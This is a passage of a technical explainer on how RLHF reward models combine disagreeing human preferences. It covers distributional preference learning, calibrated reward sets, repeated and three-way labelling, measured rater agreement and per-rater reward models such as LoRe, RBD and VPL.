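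The test of the method used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person. The average distortion in the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. Since the comparisons were simulated from a model, the experiment doesn't test whether real people share a noise scale, which the guarantee still assumes. The method also requires each user's group memberships during both training and use, so its improvement comes from supplying some of the context that was hidden.

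### The incentive to misreport

Raters who know how training combines their labels may have a reason to lie. Voting theorists have long known this about the Borda count, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that pooled reward models inherit the problem. In the population with responses A, B and C, the 60 per cent who love A actually prefer B to C, and B gets the highest score. If just over a sixth of them claimed to prefer C to B, B's Borda count would fall below A's and A would come first.

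*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* also lists strategic reporting among the consequences of pooling people who disagree. It is less clear how much this matters in practice. A hired rater usually has little stake in the finished model, contributes a small share of the labels and doesn't know how others will vote. Users who rate responses in a product they rely on have more reason to exaggerate, and an organised group could coordinate. Changing the voting rule wouldn't remove the incentive entirely, because Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that every non-random rule for choosing among three or more outcomes either sometimes rewards misreporting or makes one voter a dictator.

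### Defences of pooling in practice

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why RLHF works as well as it does despite these faults in pooling. Developers usually collect at most one label per pair, so each pair's recorded win rate is either 0 or 100 per cent. The paper proves that, under these conditions, a response that beats every other response in the data gets the highest score. When several raters label each pair, developers can get the same result by replacing the votes with the majority's choice. Training then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks candidates by how many rivals they defeat.

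However, the theorem concerns the majority in the data, and when each pair has only one label, that majority is a single person. Suppose a different, randomly chosen rater labels each of the three pairs of A, B and C. A has a 36 per cent chance of winning both its comparisons (0.6 × 0.6), and so does B (0.4 × 0.9), although a majority of the population prefers A to B. A reward model that learns from many similar pairs will also tend to average their labels, which brings back the intermediate percentages that the theorem excludes.

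Taking a majority vote on each pair does put A first, but it makes the student-aid case worse. The information got 41.5 per cent of the votes, but the majority vote records only that it lost, so the pooled model loses the evidence that the question was close. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation, that RLHF fails their own criterion for representing separate groups fairly.

Pooling is easier to defend where raters agree. If every rater prefers one response to another, that response ranks higher in everyone's list and so has the higher Borda count, whatever else they disagree about. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) uses the Borda theorem to argue that a pooled reward can recover a component that all users share, such as a penalty for unsafe behaviour, even when their other goals conflict. This could explain much of RLHF's success if most of what RLHF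 teaches is uncontroversial, like answering the question and writing clearly. The argument doesn't apply to the goldfish poems, where raters disagree about the thing being scored.

### Predicting a spread for each response

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning (DPL), which keeps anonymous labels but predicts a range of utilities for each response. In the mean-and-variance version, the network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s, which describe a normal curve. If a rater chooses a over b, the loss is

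$$L = -\ln \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(a) - \mu(b)}{\sqrt{s(a)^2 + s(b)^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. This is Thurstone's law with a separate spread for each response and no correlation. If a's mean is 1 higher than b's and both spreads are 1, the model predicts that a wins 76 per cent of the time. If a's spread is 3, the prediction falls to 62 per cent. Another version, which they call categorical, spreads probability over ten fixed utility levels and so can have several peaks.

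To measure how much hidden context a dataset contains, they compare the variation between responses with the spread within each one:

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(a)]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(a)] + \mathbb{E}[s(a)^2]}$$

A value of 1 means that the responses account for all the variation in utility, and a lower value means that hidden context accounts for more of it. On HH-RLHF, the mean-and-variance model gave 0.89 for helpfulness labels, 0.77 for harmlessness labels and 0.53 for both together. The categorical model gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both models detected the mixture, but they gave quite different values for the same data, so the values are useful only for comparisons within one model.

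The mixture was also partly artificial. In the original dataset, harmful requests mostly had labels for harmlessness and ordinary requests had labels for helpfulness, so a network could infer the objective from the prompt. To hide the objective, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data for the opposite one. The results show that DPL can detect two deliberately mixed objectives, but they don't measure how much hidden context the original dataset had. A low r² also doesn't identify the cause, because the spreads widen both when individual raters are inconsistent and when raters disagree with each other.

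DPL lets a developer be cautious by using a score near the bottom of each response's predicted range. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on 187 pairs of responses, one safe and one jailbroken (a harmful answer that a user had tricked a chatbot into giving). A standard reward model trained on the combined labels preferred the jailbroken response in 25 per cent of pairs. The categorical DPL model preferred it in 32 per cent when it used the mean, but in 13 per cent when it used the bottom percentile. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66 per cent either way, compared with 68 per cent for the standard model. The test did not measure how a chatbot trained on either reward model would behave.

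The same caution would hurt the low-income students. Even if DPL correctly estimated the utilities of including the aid information, −1 for most students and +10 for the rest, the lowest is −1, which is worse than the 0 from leaving it out. Averaging the utilities would give the better answer here, but the impossibility theorem applies to DPL's means as well as to ordinary scores.

A spread for each response also doesn't show which raters agree across responses. Suppose every rater values a haiku at 0, while half value a sonnet at 1 and half at −1, with the same split for a limerick. The raters who like the sonnet may be the ones who like the limerick or the ones who dislike it. The spreads are the same either way, and so are the labels, because every pair splits 50/50. But a developer who let users choose between the sonnet and the limerick would please everyone if different people liked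 each one, and only half of them if the same people liked both.

### Calibrated sets of reward functions

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) replace the single score with a set of weighted reward functions, each of which scores every response. The set is calibrated if, for every pair, the total weight of the functions that favour one response equals the share of raters who prefer it. Three functions are enough for the population with responses A, B and C. One ranks them ABC with a weight of 60 per cent, one BCA with 30 per cent, and one CBA with 10 per cent. Together they reproduce all three win rates exactly, which no single set of Bradley-Terry scores can do. A calibrated set can also represent a population whose majorities form a cycle.

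The number of functions needn't grow with the number of raters. Halpern and colleagues prove that halving the average squared error takes at most about twice as many functions, and that removing the functions most at odds with the population reduces accuracy by only a limited amount. No efficient algorithm can find a perfectly calibrated set, even with one prompt and known win rates, unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Halpern and colleagues therefore add reward models one at a time, training each on the error left by the earlier ones. This requires several votes on each pair, but typical datasets keep only the majority's choice.

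They tested the method on four datasets, three with human raters and one with simulated preferences. On all four, two to four reward models came closer to the actual vote shares than any single reward function could. That comparison assumes that a single function predicts a unanimous vote for the response it scores higher, so a 60/40 split like the goldfish poems' counts as a squared error of 0.16. A pooled Bradley-Terry model that predicted 60 per cent would have no error on that pair. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a few rankings can represent disagreement than that they predict votes better than a pooled model.

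Separate rankings are useful mainly after training. A developer can train a language model on each function, then show users several answers, let them pick a model, or sample a model according to its weight. But calibration depends only on order, so a calibrated set doesn't measure how strongly anyone feels and can't be used to determine average utility.

Calibration also doesn't determine whether the same people like both the sonnet and the limerick. One calibrated set has a function that ranks both above the haiku and another that ranks both below it. A different set has one function that ranks the sonnet above the haiku and the limerick below it, and another that does the reverse. All four functions describe coherent tastes, and both sets match every vote share. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise vote shares can't determine how many people would put a given response first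 among three or more. In this example, the haiku is the favourite of half the population under the first set and of nobody under the second.

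## What labels can reveal about disagreement

Vote shares can't show whether the raters who like a sonnet also like a limerick, or why raters disagree about a single pair. If individual raters waver, it makes sense for a developer to average more labels. If their tastes differ, the developer might give different users different responses. If they have no preference between the two responses, the labels shouldn't count for much. Distinguishing these cases requires other kinds of data, such as a second label from the same rater or a choice among three responses.

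### Three worlds behind an even split

Saravanan and colleagues code a choice of response A as +1 and a choice of B as −1. They code any other reaction as 0, whether the rater sees a tie, would rather not choose, or thinks the two can't be compared. Each rater has a stable type, which sets the rater's average answer m and the probability a of a 0. Three quantities then describe a population's view of a pair:

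- **Aggregate preference**, μ, is the average of m across raters.
- **Persistent disagreement**, τ, is the variance of m across raters.
- **The non-binary share**, α, is the average of a.

Most labelling tools require a choice, so in the model, a rater whose reaction is 0 picks either option with equal probability. The share of labels for A is then (1 + μ)/2, which doesn't involve τ or α.

Suppose A wins exactly half the labels. This could happen if every rater has a definite preference at each reading, but that preference is equally likely to be for A or B. It could also happen if half the raters always choose A and half always choose B, or if nobody has a preference and everyone chooses at random.

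| World | μ, τ, α | Labels for A | Raters who switch when asked again | Raters who abstain if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every rater wavers | 0, 0, 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always choose A, half always B | 0, 1, 0 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| All are indifferent but must choose | 0, 0, 1 | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Anonymous labels have the same distribution in all three worlds, so collecting a million of them would only confirm the 50 per cent. Saravanan and colleagues prove that any test that uses only these labels to decide between two of the worlds will be wrong at least half the time in one of them.

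They also calculate the exact ranges that the labels allow. For the goldfish poems, a 60/40 split means that μ is 0.2 and the non-binary share could be anything from 0 to 0.8. At the upper limit, 80 per cent of raters toss coins and the other 20 per cent all prefer the first poem, so it gets 40 per cent of the labels from the first group and 20 per cent from the second. Persistent disagreement could be anything from 0 to 0.96 − α.

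### Asking the same rater twice

The fourth column of the table distinguishes the second world from the others, because it is the only one where raters never switch their answers. Most populations will fall between these extremes. Comparing how often raters disagree with each other to how often they disagree with themselves measures where a population falls.

Let p be one rater's probability of choosing A, and P the average of p over all raters. Two different raters disagree if one chooses A and the other B, which has probability

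$$D_{\text{between}} = 2P(1-P)$$

One rater who answers twice gives different answers with probability 2p(1 − p). Averaging over raters gives

$$D_{\text{within}} = 2P - 2\,\mathbb{E}[p^2]$$

Subtracting the second from the first leaves

$$D_{\text{between}} - D_{\text{within}} = 2\left(\mathbb{E}[p^2] - P^2\right) = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p) = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

The last step holds because coding the labels as +1 and −1 makes m equal to 2p − 1, so the variance of m is four times the variance of p. The gap between the two rates of disagreement is therefore half the persistent component.

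For the goldfish poems, two randomly chosen raters disagree 48 per cent of the time. If each rater also switches 48 per cent of the time, none of the disagreement persists. If half the raters choose the first poem with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.3, a rater switches 30 per cent of the time on average. The gap between the disagreement and switching rates is then 18 points, and τ is 0.36, compared with 0.96 if tastes were fixed.

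The derivation assumes that, among raters of the same type, a rater's second answer doesn't depend on the first. The assumption fails if raters remember their answers. Suppose every rater is equally likely to choose either response, but 70 per cent of them remember their first answer and repeat it. Half of the other 30 per cent switch, so the within-rater disagreement rate is 15 per cent. Two different raters still disagree 50 per cent of the time. The gap of 35 points implies a τ of 0.7, even though no rater has a stable preference.

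A developer can make raters less likely to remember their earlier answers by waiting a few weeks, swapping the order of the responses and mixing the repeated pairs in with new ones. But some raters' tastes will change during the wait, and the calculation will misclassify them as waverers.

A rater who misreads the instructions the same way both times also adds to τ. Saravanan and colleagues say that persistent disagreement can come from different values, but also from different grading standards or readings of the task. Repeated labels can therefore show whether the variation is between people or between occasions, but not whether either side is mistaken.

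In economics, Liang (2016), in *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data*, tries to separate error from taste by assuming that inconsistent choices come from people imperfectly pursuing a small number of preferences. An analyst can then recover the number of preferences by keeping both that number and the number of unexplained choices low. The method treats a choice as an error when explaining it doesn't justify adding another preference. That is reasonable for occasional slips, but a rare taste could also be counted as error.

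### Letting raters decline to choose

Letting raters abstain identifies the third world. The share who abstain is α, and the difference between the shares choosing A and B is μ. Abstention doesn't reveal τ, because wavering raters and raters with fixed opposite tastes would both still choose. To measure all three quantities, a developer also needs repeats.

Without a no-preference option, anonymous labels may not even determine μ. Suppose 20 per cent of raters prefer the first goldfish poem, 40 per cent prefer the second, and 40 per cent have no preference but always click the poem shown first. The first poem gets 60 per cent of the labels, although twice as many people prefer the second. Showing the poems in random order would fix this bias, but not a tendency among indifferent raters to pick the longer poem.

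A single "no preference" button also mixes different reactions. Some raters may press it because they think two poems are equally good, others because they can't weigh a funny poem against a sad one. Saravanan and colleagues show that measuring the two groups requires separate buttons. Offering the buttons twice would show whether the same people keep abstaining. All of this assumes that raters use the option sincerely. A tired rater with a mild preference may find it easier to abstain, which would inflate α.

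Saravanan and colleagues tested their methods only on synthetic data. They simulated pairs with little persistent disagreement and few non-binary reactions, pairs with a lot of persistent disagreement, and pairs with many non-binary reactions. Each pair had 512 anonymous labels, plus 2 to 64 repeats and as many answers with abstention allowed. A rule that used only the anonymous labels did about as well as guessing. Repeats identified the pairs with persistent disagreement, and abstention identified those with many non-binary reactions, but only the two together reliably sorted all three kinds. The simulated raters had no memory and abstained sincerely, so the tests check the algebra and the sample sizes rather than the assumptions about people.

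### Choosing among three responses

Repeated labels cover only one pair of responses at a time. To learn how raters' tastes for different responses are related, a developer could ask each rater to pick a favourite from three responses.

In the earlier example of the sonnet, the limerick and the haiku, each rater has a utility of 1 or −1 for the first two and 0 for the haiku. If the same half of the raters likes both the sonnet and the limerick, the other half dislikes both, and the haiku gets 50 per cent of first choices. If one half likes only the sonnet and the other half likes only the limerick, everybody prefers something to the haiku and it gets no first choices. Every pair splits 50/50 in both cases. If raters waver in the way the Bradley-Terry formula assumes, the difference is smaller, with the haiku getting 37 per cent of first choices in the first case and 24 per cent in the second.

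Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) give the general version in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*. Like Ge and colleagues, they assign each rater a private list of weights for a response's features. If half the population has one list of weights and the other half has exactly the opposite list, every pair of responses splits the population evenly, whether the weights are large, small or zero. One comparison per rater therefore can't determine how the weights are distributed, even with infinitely many raters.

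Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem from a 2012 paper by Fox and other economists to show that one choice among three responses from each rater can reveal how tastes differ across raters. The theorem requires the features to be known and to vary enough in every direction, including around zero. Which responses a rater sees must not depend on the rater's tastes, and very extreme weights on the features must be rare enough. The random variation in each rater's judgments must also follow the usual Gumbel distribution.

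Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) reach a matching result for Thurstone's normal curve in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*. They let the utilities of different responses be correlated, so a rater who likes one poem may be more likely to like another. With three or more responses, infinitely many combinations of average utilities and correlations give the same percentages for every pair. Adding choices among three responses leaves only one combination, apart from the arbitrary zero and unit of the scale.

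Part of their argument is simple enough to do by hand. In Block and Marschak's terms, response B beats C in three of the six possible orders: ABC, BAC and BCA. It is the favourite in the last two, so

$$P(ABC) = P(B \text{ beats } C) - P(B \text{ is the favourite of the three})$$

The same subtraction works for the other five orders. It assumes only that both kinds of choice come from the same population of rankings, and does not require a Gumbel or normal distribution.

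With more responses, the labels have to be supplemented by further assumptions. *Partial Identification of Heterogeneity in Preference Orderings Over Discrete Choices* (Sher, Fox and colleagues, 2011) shows that without an assumed formula, choices from varying sets of options narrow down the distribution of rankings but do not determine it. The stronger theorems therefore depend partly on their assumed formulas.

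The number of three-way choices needed for accurate estimates also grows in proportion to the square of the number of responses, as Cherapanamjeri and colleagues show. A thousand responses would take on the order of a million choices, and greater accuracy would take more. Reward modelling involves far more responses, so a developer would have to describe them by shared features, as Chidambaram and colleagues do.

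A rater who picks a favourite from three options still gives only one answer on one occasion. Suppose every rater is in the mood for both the sonnet and the limerick on half of all days and for neither on the other half. First choices would look the same as if half the population permanently liked both and the other half liked neither. Under the theorem, this pattern implies that raters differ from one another, because the theorem assumes that any wavering is independent from one response to the next, which rules out such moods. Choices among three show which tastes occur together, but repeated choices by the same rater are needed to show whether those tastes last. Saravanan and colleagues also describe the two methods as complementary.

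Many comparisons from one rater can also reveal that rater's weights. Calculating the weights of two features, such as rhyme and originality, requires two suitably different pairs of responses, and a thousand features require at least a thousand pairs. The number of labels would be higher, because the calculation uses the rater's probability of choosing each response, which a single label doesn't give.

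Chidambaram and colleagues tested the advantage of three-way choices with simulated raters who picked phrases that suited their personalities. Two of the three personalities were exact opposites, and each rater made one choice. A method that sorts raters into hidden groups predicted the choices of the two opposed personalities with 58 per cent accuracy each when trained on three-way choices, compared with 52 and 55 per cent when trained on pairs. For the third personality, accuracy was slightly lower with three-way choices, at 63 per cent compared with 65. When the true groups were known and data was plentiful, accuracy was between 71 and 77 per cent. The results are consistent with the theory, but the improvement is small, and part of it may come from the extra information in each answer, since choosing a favourite from three options ranks it above two others instead of one.

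### What one model for everyone would need

A developer who can't tell users apart has to serve them all with one language model. Shirali and colleagues argue that this model should maximise the average reward across types of user. Their reason is that each type's Bradley-Terry scores include an arbitrary constant, so any method of combining the scores should rank responses in the same order whatever the constants are. They prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums do this.

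Suppose one type of user scores response A at 3 and B at 1, and another scores A at 0 and B at 1. A developer who tries to protect the worst-off type by maximising the lowest score would choose B, since its lowest score is 1 and A's is 0. Adding 5 to both of the second type's scores doesn't change its predicted choices, but the lowest scores become 3 for A and 1 for B, so the developer would now choose A. A has the higher average both times. Giving every user equal weight is therefore the natural option, though Shirali and colleagues accept that a policymaker might have reasons to give disadvantaged people more weight.

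Their proof covers only rules that score each response independently of the others. Chidambaram and colleagues use a different rule, which minimises the largest regret of any type. A type's regret is the reward it loses compared with the policy that suits it best, so the arbitrary constants cancel. In the example, choosing A gives the second type a regret of 1, while choosing B gives the first type a regret of 2, so this rule picks A. Average reward is a well-motivated target, but the arbitrary constants don't rule out every method that prioritises the worst-off.

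Anonymous labels aren't enough to recover the average. Siththaranjan and colleagues and Procaccia and colleagues proved this, and Shirali and colleagues extend the proofs to any continuous relation between reward and choice. Shirali and colleagues also show that no method that minimises an average loss over anonymous labels, as reward-model training does, can reliably estimate how much score gaps differ between the types.

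That variance would help, because it explains much of the error in a pooled model. If Δ is the gap between two responses for a given user and Δ̄ is its average, the share of labels favouring the higher-scoring response is approximately

$$\sigma(\bar\Delta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\mathrm{Var}(\Delta)$$

where σ″ is the curvature of the sigmoid. A pooled model keeps only the first term. Suppose half the users have a gap of 0 and half a gap of 4, so the average is 2 and the variance is 4. The first term predicts that 88 per cent of labels favour the better response. The true share is 74 per cent, and adding the second term gives 72.

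Two labels from each person are enough to estimate the variance. Shirali and colleagues train a network to predict how the same person will answer two comparisons. They then ask it about the same comparison twice, to get the probability J₁ that the person chooses a given response both times and the probability J₂ that the person chooses it only the first time. The estimate is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\Delta) \approx \frac{J_1 - (J_1 + J_2)^2}{\sigma'(\bar\Delta)^2}$$

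where σ′ is the slope of the sigmoid. The top of the fraction is the variance of p, a quarter of Saravanan and colleagues' τ. The difference is that nobody has to answer the same question twice, since the network can learn from any two comparisons that one person labelled. This avoids the problem of memory, but the network has to extrapolate to identical comparisons it may never have seen.

The correction is approximate. In the example with gaps of 0 and 4, the formula puts the variance at 5.3 instead of 4, which would lower the predicted share to 67 per cent. The correction fails when a few people feel very strongly. In the student-aid case, the corrected prediction is minus 16 per cent, even with the true variance. Shirali and colleagues set a minimum for the probability before taking its logarithm, which keeps training stable but does not correct the prediction.

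In a small simulation with 40 possible responses and three types of user, average reward was highest for responses that suited the two outer types. Ordinary DPO favoured the compromise in the middle. The corrected version moved towards the outer responses, and did better when the correction was stronger than theoretically recommended.

A developer can aim for the exact average gap across types if a member of every type labels every pair and the developer keeps only the pairs on which all types agree. For two types with gaps of 3 and −1, both choose the first response 25.6 per cent of the time and both choose the second 3.5 per cent of the time. The ratio of these percentages is 7.39, and its natural logarithm is 2, the sum of the gaps. Dividing by the number of types gives the average of 1, while pooling all the labels would give a gap of only 0.45.

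Keeping only the comparisons on which all the types agree means discarding 71 per cent of the data. With ten types that each split evenly, all ten would agree on only 0.2 per cent of comparisons. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types of Bradley-Terry raters, any consistent method that trains the language model directly on the labels, as DPO does, must ignore every comparison on which the types disagree. A method is consistent if it reaches the right answer with unlimited data. A developer can avoid discarding these comparisons by first training a reward model for each type and then averaging the models, but this requires more training and storage.

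Their test on HH-RLHF used three simulated types who preferred long, short and medium-length text. Training on agreements raised the share of test pairs ranked in line with the average reward from 89.6 to 93.9 per cent for a reward model and from 67.4 to 71.7 per cent for DPO. But to build the dataset, the researchers drew new answers for each pair until all three types agreed. Because this kept every pair, the test did not show the drawback that their theorem describes. Real raters would have to answer the same question repeatedly and would probably remember it.

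### Agreement in real datasets

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured agreement between raters in MultiPref, which Jha also analysed, and HelpSteer2. MultiPref had four raters per pair, who could call a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five people gave each response in about 12,000 pairs a score from 1 to 5. The researchers used a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones. It is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

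"Diverging Preferences: When do Annotators Disagree and do Models Know?" defines a pair as diverging if raters disagreed about which response was better, leaving out pairs on which everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference. About 39 per cent of MultiPref pairs and 24 per cent of HelpSteer2 pairs were diverging. On 11 per cent of MultiPref pairs and 15 per cent of HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one rater who thought it significantly better.

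These rates don't show how much of the disagreement persists. If all raters were alike and each picked the better response 88 per cent of the time, four of them would still fail to agree on 40 per cent of pairs, close to the MultiPref figure.

Estimating τ requires knowing how often raters disagree with themselves. That rate cannot be calculated from either dataset, because the labels for each pair come from different people. Jha found that two experts judging the same MultiPref pair disagreed about half the time. Given that finding, τ would be 0.1 if an expert who saw the pair again would switch 45 per cent of the time, but 0.8 if the expert would switch 10 per cent of the time.

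Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement by reading diverging pairs. They developed a list of ten causes from 100 examples in each dataset, and three of them then classified 50 new examples from each. The most relevant causes were:

| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
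| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

A pair can have several causes of disagreement, so the columns don't add up to 100. In one MultiPref example, a user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the raters disagree over a 356-word answer and a 53-word one. In a HelpSteer2 example, the user tells the chatbot to pretend to be a database server. One response describes itself as a server and the other shows a command prompt, and both are fair readings of the request.

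Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preference rather than mistakes. Their table is good evidence that the raters often had something real to disagree about. It is weaker evidence that each rater's preferences last, since a rater may like a long answer in the morning and a short one in the afternoon. The researchers also inferred the causes from their own reading of the pairs, and their agreement was moderate (kappa of about 0.6). Still, raters probably have some lasting views about length and format, so wavering alone seems unlikely to explain the disagreement.

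Real reward models can miss even the aggregate preference, which anonymous labels determine under the fair-coin assumption. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry models on both datasets. The models' predictions for diverging pairs resembled those for pairs on which raters agreed, even when training used every rater's label instead of the majority vote. Models that matched the vote shares should have made less confident predictions for the diverging pairs. A network that has to infer the split on a pair from other pairs may not recover it, even though the split is in the data.

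### Whether datasets keep rater identities

Many published datasets leave out the information these methods need. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 originally included only the combined judgment for each pair, and the HelpSteer2 release also dropped the examples with the most disagreement. Zhang and colleagues released the individual labels with the help of the datasets' creators. Shirali and colleagues note that developers often can't observe who gave a label.

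Individual labels show how the votes on a pair split, but linking one person's votes across pairs requires each rater to have a consistent ID, which can be anonymous. Without these IDs, a developer can't estimate the variance from two labels by the same person or fit a separate reward function to each rater. Even with IDs, a developer can measure how often raters contradict themselves only if the raters were asked the same question twice.

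## A separate reward function for each rater

When a dataset records who gave each label, a developer can fit a per-rater model, in which each rater u has personal scores:

$$P(u \text{ chooses } a \text{ over } b) = \sigma(r_u(a) - r_u(b))$$

One rater can then have a reward gap of 2.2 between the goldfish poems, which gives a 90 per cent chance of choosing the first, while another has a gap of −0.85, which gives a 30 per cent chance. A pooled model fitted to equal numbers of labels from both would assign every rater a gap of 0.41.

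*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) uses a game to show how much knowing the rater could help. A player picks one of two responses and wins if a randomly drawn rater prefers the same one. Suppose half the raters choose the first response 90 per cent of the time and the other half choose it 30 per cent of the time. Always picking the first response wins 60 per cent of rounds. A player who knows which group the rater belongs to can pick the second response for the second group, and wins 80 per cent. If every rater had the same 60 per cent chance of choosing the first response, knowing the rater would not help.

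A separate reward function for each rater is hard to fit because most raters supply few labels. PRISM is a public dataset of conversations with language models, with feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. According to Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, PRISM users average only 5.7 conversations each. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) describe each response with 4,096 numbers, so a separate linear score for every rater would need 4,096 weights per person. Even a single taste is hard to establish from a handful of labels. In five comparisons, a rater with no preference has a 19 per cent chance of picking the rhyming poem at least four times. Per-rater models therefore have to use information from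 other raters.

### Sorting raters into types

The simplest way to share labels across raters is to assume a few types of rater, each with its own reward function. Training estimates each type's scores and each rater's probable type together, as Chidambaram and colleagues did with hidden groups.

Suppose 60 per cent of raters belong to a type that chooses rhyming poems 90 per cent of the time, and the rest belong to a type that chooses them 20 per cent of the time. Before a new rater labels anything, they have a 62 per cent chance of choosing a rhyming poem. If they choose rhyming poems twice, the probability that they belong to the first type rises to 97 per cent, and the probability that they choose a rhyming poem next rises to 88 per cent. Two labels are enough to change the prediction this much because the model has already learned each type's preferences from other raters' labels.

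The number of types becomes a problem when tastes vary independently. If liking rhyme is unrelated to liking brevity, those two tastes make four types, and ten such tastes make 1,024. A new rater may also fit none of the existing types. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) argue in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* that developers must then train a new reward model or retrain the old ones.

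### Shared features with individual weights

Ten independent tastes need only ten numbers per rater if each rater has a weight for each taste:

$$r_u(a) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\, f_k(a)$$

All raters share the same features f, but each rater has their own weights w. Ge and colleagues' raters also had their own weights, but here the features must be learned in training as well. In low-rank reward modelling (LoRe), a 2025 method, each feature is a weighted sum of the numbers that a pretrained reward model uses to describe a response. With eight features, a new rater needs eight weights instead of 4,096.

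In the earlier example, the first goldfish poem scored 3 for rhyme and 1 for originality, and the second scored 1 and 2. The differences are 2 and −1, so a rater with weights w₁ and w₂ has a gap of 2w₁ − w₂ between the poems. LoRe requires the weights to be non-negative and to add up to 1. A rater who weights the features equally has a gap of 0.5 and chooses the first poem 62 per cent of the time. A rater with weights of 0.2 for rhyme and 0.8 for originality has a gap of −0.4 and chooses it 40 per cent of the time.

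A rater's choices on one pair also help predict their choices on another. If someone chooses the first goldfish poem in 60 per cent of such comparisons, their weight on rhyme must be about 0.47. Suppose one poem in another pair scores 1 lower for rhyme but 3 higher for originality. The same weights give that poem a reward 1.13 higher than the other's, so the rater should choose it 76 per cent of the time.

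LoRe's restriction on the weights limits the preferences it can represent. It can't represent a rater who dislikes rhyme, since that takes a negative weight, and it can't give any rater a chance below 27 per cent or above 88 per cent of choosing the first goldfish poem. Training can get round this by adding a second feature that measures the absence of rhyme. Eldagla and colleagues tested LoRe on simulated raters whose tastes often conflicted. It predicted 51 per cent of choices with one feature, about the same as guessing, and 89 per cent with two. Their own method, reward basis decomposition (RBD), allows negative weights and reached 89 per cent with one feature.

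RBD also splits each rater's weights into a part that everyone shares and a personal deviation:

$$w_u = \bar w + \delta_u$$

Setting every δ to zero leaves a pooled model with the same features, so the change in accuracy measures how much the personal part contributes. The weights are harder to interpret, because training could double one feature and halve everyone's weight on it, or replace two features with their sum and difference and adjust the weights to match, without changing any prediction. A large weight on one feature therefore doesn't mean that a rater likes any particular thing.

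Barreto and colleagues use the same structure. When a new person arrives, they freeze the features and fit only the weights, which is an ordinary logistic regression with few unknowns. They also ask how a developer should spend a fixed labelling budget. For m raters with n labels each, their bound on the difference between the training loss and the true loss is roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{W/n + B}{m}}$$

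when m is large. W is the variance of the loss among one rater's labels, and B is the variance of the average loss between raters. More labels per rater reduce only the first term. If W and B are equal, 1,000 labels from 100 raters give a bound about 2.3 times as large as one label from each of 1,000 raters.

A developer should still recruit many raters and collect several labels from each. The bound concerns how reliably the training loss measures performance across a population, and the argument samples raters with replacement, so the same people eventually return. If they never returned, the developer couldn't estimate anyone's weights. Barreto and colleagues also show that when all raters agree, a per-rater model can't lower the best achievable loss and will generally need more data, so the pooled model is the better choice.

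### A hidden variable inferred from past labels

Variational preference learning (VPL) replaces the explicit weights with a short list of numbers z that summarises a rater. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, train two networks together. The encoder reads some of a rater's past labels and produces a normal distribution over z. The reward model takes z as an extra input, so

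$$P(a \text{ beats } b \mid z) = \sigma(r(a,z) - r(b,z))$$

Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\big[\ln P(\text{label} \mid z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid \text{past labels})\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

where q is the encoder's distribution and p(z) is a prior, the distribution assumed for a rater about whom nothing is known. The first term rewards a z that predicts the rater's labels. The second charges for moving away from the prior, so past labels affect z only if they improve predictions enough to pay for it. Scores no longer have to be weighted sums of features. The encoder's distribution also indicates how uncertain it is about a rater, which a developer can use to choose the most informative next question.

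Poddar and colleagues report that VPL outperformed earlier methods by 10 to 25 per cent on language tasks with conflicting user preferences. With sparse labels, however, the encoder can fail to distinguish raters, a problem known as posterior collapse. If it gives every rater the same z, VPL becomes equivalent to a pooled model.

Lee and colleagues combine an encoder with shared features in variational reward factorization (VRF). The encoder turns each past label into a normal distribution, and VRF combines these distributions, giving more weight to narrower ones. If one has mean 2 and variance 1 and another has mean −1 and variance 4, the combined distribution has mean 1.4 and variance 0.8. The rater's weights on the features depend on how close this distribution is to each feature's learned reference point. The training loss also moves a prediction towards 50 per cent when the features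 that matter to the rater rank a pair differently.

An encoder handles a new rater quickly because it doesn't fit any weights. Excluding the time to process the text, Lee and colleagues measured 0.2 milliseconds per rater for VPL and 0.6 for VRF, compared with 83 to 114 for methods that fit weights step by step.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

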